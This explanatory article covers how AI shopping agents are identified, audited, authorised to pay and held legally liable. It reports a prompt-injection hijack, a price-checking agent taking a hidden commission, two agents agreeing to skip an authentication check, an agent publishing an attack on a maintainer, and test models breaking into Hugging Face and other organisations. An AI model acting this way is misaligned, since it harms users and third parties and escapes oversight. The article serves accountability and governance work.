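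A token proves what Ana permitted, but that can include purchases she wouldn't be happy with. The payment provider can check whether the token allows a purchase, but all three bad purchases pass that check. Ana could narrow the permission by specifying the type of lens mount, but she can't write down everything she cares about.

Human assistants also get incomplete instructions, and the law fills the gaps by treating them as having some implied authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares this approach with efforts to make AI systems follow what people want. It argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to two other concerns of agency law, an agent's loyalty and its effect on third parties. No token would reveal the price checker's disloyalty.

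Valid credentials can make Ana's position worse. After the hijack, the seller can produce a signature showing that her agent placed the order, but the payment data contains no evidence of the hidden text.

### Two agents that agreed to skip a check

Credentials are also useless if nobody checks them. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup with two organisations, each with two agents. Every agent had an identifier and signed credentials. Language models decided when to ask for a credential and what to do next, while ordinary software did the cryptography. The models' instructions required both agents in a conversation to prove who they were.

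In one run, an agent was asking another for a new credential when one of them failed to authenticate. They agreed that a check in one direction was enough, and the issuing agent went ahead. If the agent that failed was the one asking, an impostor could get a genuine credential this way, and anyone who checked it later would see a valid signature.

This happened once in more than 800 runs, but the tests did not include an attacker trying to talk an agent out of the check. Other runs failed harmlessly, for instance when a model misspelled part of a credential, which invalidated its signature. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues warn against generalising from their prototype, and the models they used, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families, are now old. They plan to move the routine steps into ordinary software, which seems wise because an attacker can't persuade a program that requires two valid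 signatures to accept one.

### Connecting everyone's records

After a bad purchase, the seller, the payment provider and both agents' operators may each have a log, but Ana can't easily tell which entries belong together. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request made to the IETF in May for a session that could lead to a working group on this problem. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but Flanagan reports that an AUDIT session took place at the November meeting in San Francisco.

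The most detailed description of the idea is *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a September draft by two proponents that has no official standing at the IETF. In its example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket with no right to cancel. The traveller's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent are all involved. Without connected records, the traveller can't tell which agent was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

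The draft proposes four types of record, which in Ana's purchase might contain the following.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Ana asks for a camera that fits her old lenses, for at most 300 euros |
| Delegation | Her agent lets the price checker read sale prices until 7:30 |
| Action | Copy 7f3 pays the seller 280 euros |
| Authorization transition | Ana raises the limit to 320 euros |

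All the records from one task share a trace number, and each one refers to the event that led to it. A simplified record of the payment might look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "trace-abc",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": "shopping-agent/7f3",
  "on_behalf_of": "ana",
  "action": "pay camera-seller 280 EUR"
}
```

An auditor could look up Ana's original request under `int-001` and compare it with what the agent bought. If the listing showed a lens mount that doesn't fit her lenses, the agent misread either her request or the listing.

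The hijack is harder to prove. To protect privacy, Kühlewind and Birkholz want records to contain a hash of the data an agent receives instead of the data itself, where possible. If the seller deletes the hidden text and nobody kept a copy, the hash won't show the auditor what the agent was told to do.

The auditor could compare the cheating price checker's answer with the prices the marketplace recorded sending it. That would show that the answer was wrong, but not that a commission was the reason, because the seller paid the commission outside this transaction.

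An operator could also alter its own agent's records. The draft therefore separates the agent from the service that stores and signs its records, and proposes registering important ones in a public log, much as ANS does with registrations. Evidence about the software that produced a record can also be added. But the design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude. It also helps explain harm only afterwards, since preventing it in real time is outside the draft's scope.

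Records can be connected only if every participant passes on the trace number. Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the proposal in May, asked how a chain of permissions would continue through a step that relies on a browser cookie or an API key. This happens when Ana's agent uses her logged-in browser. The trace number could also help companies link her activities, so the draft suggests using a different identifier for each service when the services don't need to match their records.

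### Checking authority at the moment of payment

An audit may come too late if nobody can reverse the payment. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe the Authority Protocol, which checks an agent's permission just before money moves. They run ChainIT, the company behind the protocol, so their paper is a vendor's description of its own design. In Ana's case, it would work roughly as follows:

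1. The system records what Ana allows her agent to do, with limits on each payment and on the total.
2. The agent proposes a payment, and the system computes a hash of the exact details, including the payee, the amount and the currency.
3. The system checks the payment against Ana's current permission. It also checks that its information about cancelled permissions is recent enough, and can require a live check for a risky payment.
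4. It reserves the money from her budget.
5. It issues a short-lived credential that works once, for this payment only.
6. The payment system uses up the credential when it pays.

Reserving the money keeps a running total, which narrower permissions for sub-agents don't do, so two sub-agents can't overspend by drawing on the same budget at once. The freshness check makes it less likely that a permission Ana cancelled at noon still works at 12:10.

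An agent can make payments within its limits without asking anyone. Paying someone new falls outside those limits, so a person has to approve the exact payment with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. Ana has never dealt with the camera seller, so she would have to approve this purchase. She might notice the wrong lens mount if her screen showed it, but she couldn't tell that the price checker had lied.

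Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its purpose. Their system can check a purpose written as a rule, such as "photographic equipment". It can't check whether this camera is the one Ana had in mind, so all three bad purchases would go through if she approved them.

### Who the law holds responsible

In law, an agent is normally a person who can commit another person, the principal, to a deal. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that AI systems, by contrast, count as property under current law. They have no legal duties, so Ana can't sue her shopping agent. Courts have to decide which person or company is responsible for the harm it causes.

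Agency law offers one way to decide whether Ana has to honour the purchase. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gives the agent, from ostensible authority. Ostensible authority arises when the principal's words or conduct suggest that the agent has authority, and the other side reasonably relies on this. Principals who want to escape liability usually argue that there was no agency or that the agent exceeded its authority.

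If a court applied these rules to software, Ana would probably have to pay for a 280-euro camera that doesn't fit her lenses, because the agent stayed within its limit and the seller did nothing wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar account for India, where an agent's order binds whoever deployed it if the agent acted within its scope. Ana and the operator could still dispute which of them deployed the agent.

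A purchase for 340 euros would exceed the actual authority Ana gave the agent. If the seller could see the 300-euro limit, it could hardly claim that it relied on a higher one. But if the agent hid the limit to get Ana a better price, the seller would have a stronger argument that it acted reasonably, which could weaken Ana's legal position.

Ana may then try to recover her loss from the operator. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has issued a legal statement for England and Wales on harm that AI causes unintentionally. In the final version, published by August 2026, the panel expects existing contract law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) to cover most cases, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

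Working out who is answerable usually starts with the contract. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) notes that a model's developer may try to exclude liability and make the company that deploys the model responsible for testing it. The operator may likewise try to pass the risk on to Ana, although consumer law may limit this.

If no contract settles the matter, Ana could sue for negligence. The taskforce thinks a developer or deployer could be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, unless that kind of harm was unforeseeable. According to Enyo Law, the factors that matter are the system's abilities, its autonomy and the supervision it received or should have received. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that the more a system can do without people, the more likely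 its developer is to be liable.

Liability for the hijack is harder to decide. According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce thinks developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable for misuse by a bad actor, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they should have prevented the misuse. Whoever hid the text is a bad actor, but Ana could argue that the operator should have guarded against hidden instructions because they are a well-known attack.

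California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Baker Botts, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. Because the law covers users as well as companies, Ana couldn't blame the agent's autonomy either. The law doesn't determine how she, the operator and the developer should share the cost.

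The European Union puts more of the burden on producers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes its producer liable for defects even if the producer wasn't negligent, including defects that arise as the system learns after its release. If the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume the product was defective, so hiding an agent's logs is risky. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help Ana recover the price of an unsuitable camera.

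*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes another approach scholars have suggested, unjust enrichment, which might suit the price checker. It lets a court make a company give up profits it made unfairly at other people's expense. Ana could use it to pursue the hidden commission if she could prove there was one.

| What went wrong | Ana's most promising claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread her instructions | Against its operator, for breach of contract or negligence | The operator's terms |
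| Hidden text hijacked it | Against whoever wrote the text, or the operator for poor security | Finding the author, or showing that the operator should have prevented it |
| The price checker cheated | Against the checker's operator | Ana's agent hired it, so she may have no contract with that company |

These are only likely outcomes. In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* found that no legal system had yet settled how to divide responsibility along such a chain, and that no court had ruled on an agent's act as such. (The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity concerned who had accessed Amazon's computers.) The paper also warns that a human reviewer can end up with blame that belongs elsewhere, unless the record shows what the reviewer could see. So if Ana approved the purchase with her fingerprint, a record of what her approval screen showed could be important evidence.

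### Making sure there is money to claim

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews several proposals from legal scholars to change liability rules. One would give AI agents limited legal personhood, so that they could make contracts and take responsibility for their conduct. Lior, a legal scholar, rejects this and would hold the people and companies behind an agent strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were careful. Lior accepts that an agent may have several principals, including its developer and its deployer, who could be liable together.

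Personhood alone wouldn't help Ana, because an agent that owns nothing can't refund 280 euros. *Operational Agency* describes a related problem in Roman law, where enslaved people had no legal personality but often ran businesses. A master could give an enslaved person a fund to manage, and creditors could claim from the master up to the value of that fund. If the master had ordered the deal, creditors could claim the full debt. A deposit behind an AI agent could work like the fund, guaranteeing customers some money while capping the owner's losses.

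Before dealing with an agent, a company may also want to know who answers for it and how well they control it. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue that customers and regulators currently depend on the deploying company's description of itself. They propose a signed profile for each deployed agent that would name an accountable owner and state what the agent may do, under what conditions and with what safeguards. A change of model could invalidate the profile. An independent assessor would check only the highest level of profile, so the lowest level would still be the company's own claim, although a court could hold the company to it.

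### How the operators came to light in three incidents

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Matplotlib charting library, rejected a code change from an account called crabby-rathbun. As Willison (2026) recounts, the AI agent behind the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him.

Public data showed much of what the agent had done, but not who ran it. According to Shambaugh's blog, the data showed 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack published eight hours in (The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). Shambaugh asked the operator to get in touch and to prove ownership by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts. Posting the key would have shown that the person controlled the agent, but not who they were.

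Six days after the attack, the operator came forward but stayed anonymous. According to The Shamblog, the operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted on its own, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person had written the post while pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account became inactive. The AI Incident Database lists the person who deployed the agent as unknown.

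In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions but didn't know which model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement.

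Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity by models it was testing, and the two companies' teams then made contact (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*). OpenAI described the models' actions as unintended. Requiring agents to sign their requests would probably not have identified OpenAI sooner, because an agent that has broken out of a test environment is unlikely to identify its operator while attacking another system.

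OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A testing partner had built the exercises, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the exercises connected to the internet. Anthropic found the break-ins within two days of starting its review and began notifying the organisations three days later. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything, so they could not have traced an agent no matter how well it identified itself.

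One of the models registered an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software, with a free email address. It uploaded a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, so PyPI could stop the attack without knowing who was behind it.

In September, Anthropic also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which it had found in August in records that its first search had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

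Even complete records didn't settle why the models acted as they did. Based on Claude's written reasoning, Anthropic said in July that the model had mostly believed it was in a simulation. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models had been reckless. A log of an agent's stated reasons is therefore weak evidence of intent, which matters if a court has to decide whether an agent made an honest mistake.

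In all three incidents, the public learned about the operator because the operator came forward, though the Matplotlib operator's name never became public. A less honest company could have kept quiet about break-ins that its victims hadn't noticed.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would do more to ensure that someone can stop an agent than to ensure that victims learn who ran it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models on government orders. Developers would have to report only certain serious events that happened outside structured testing. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models all began in tests, so the bill would probably not have required either company to report them.
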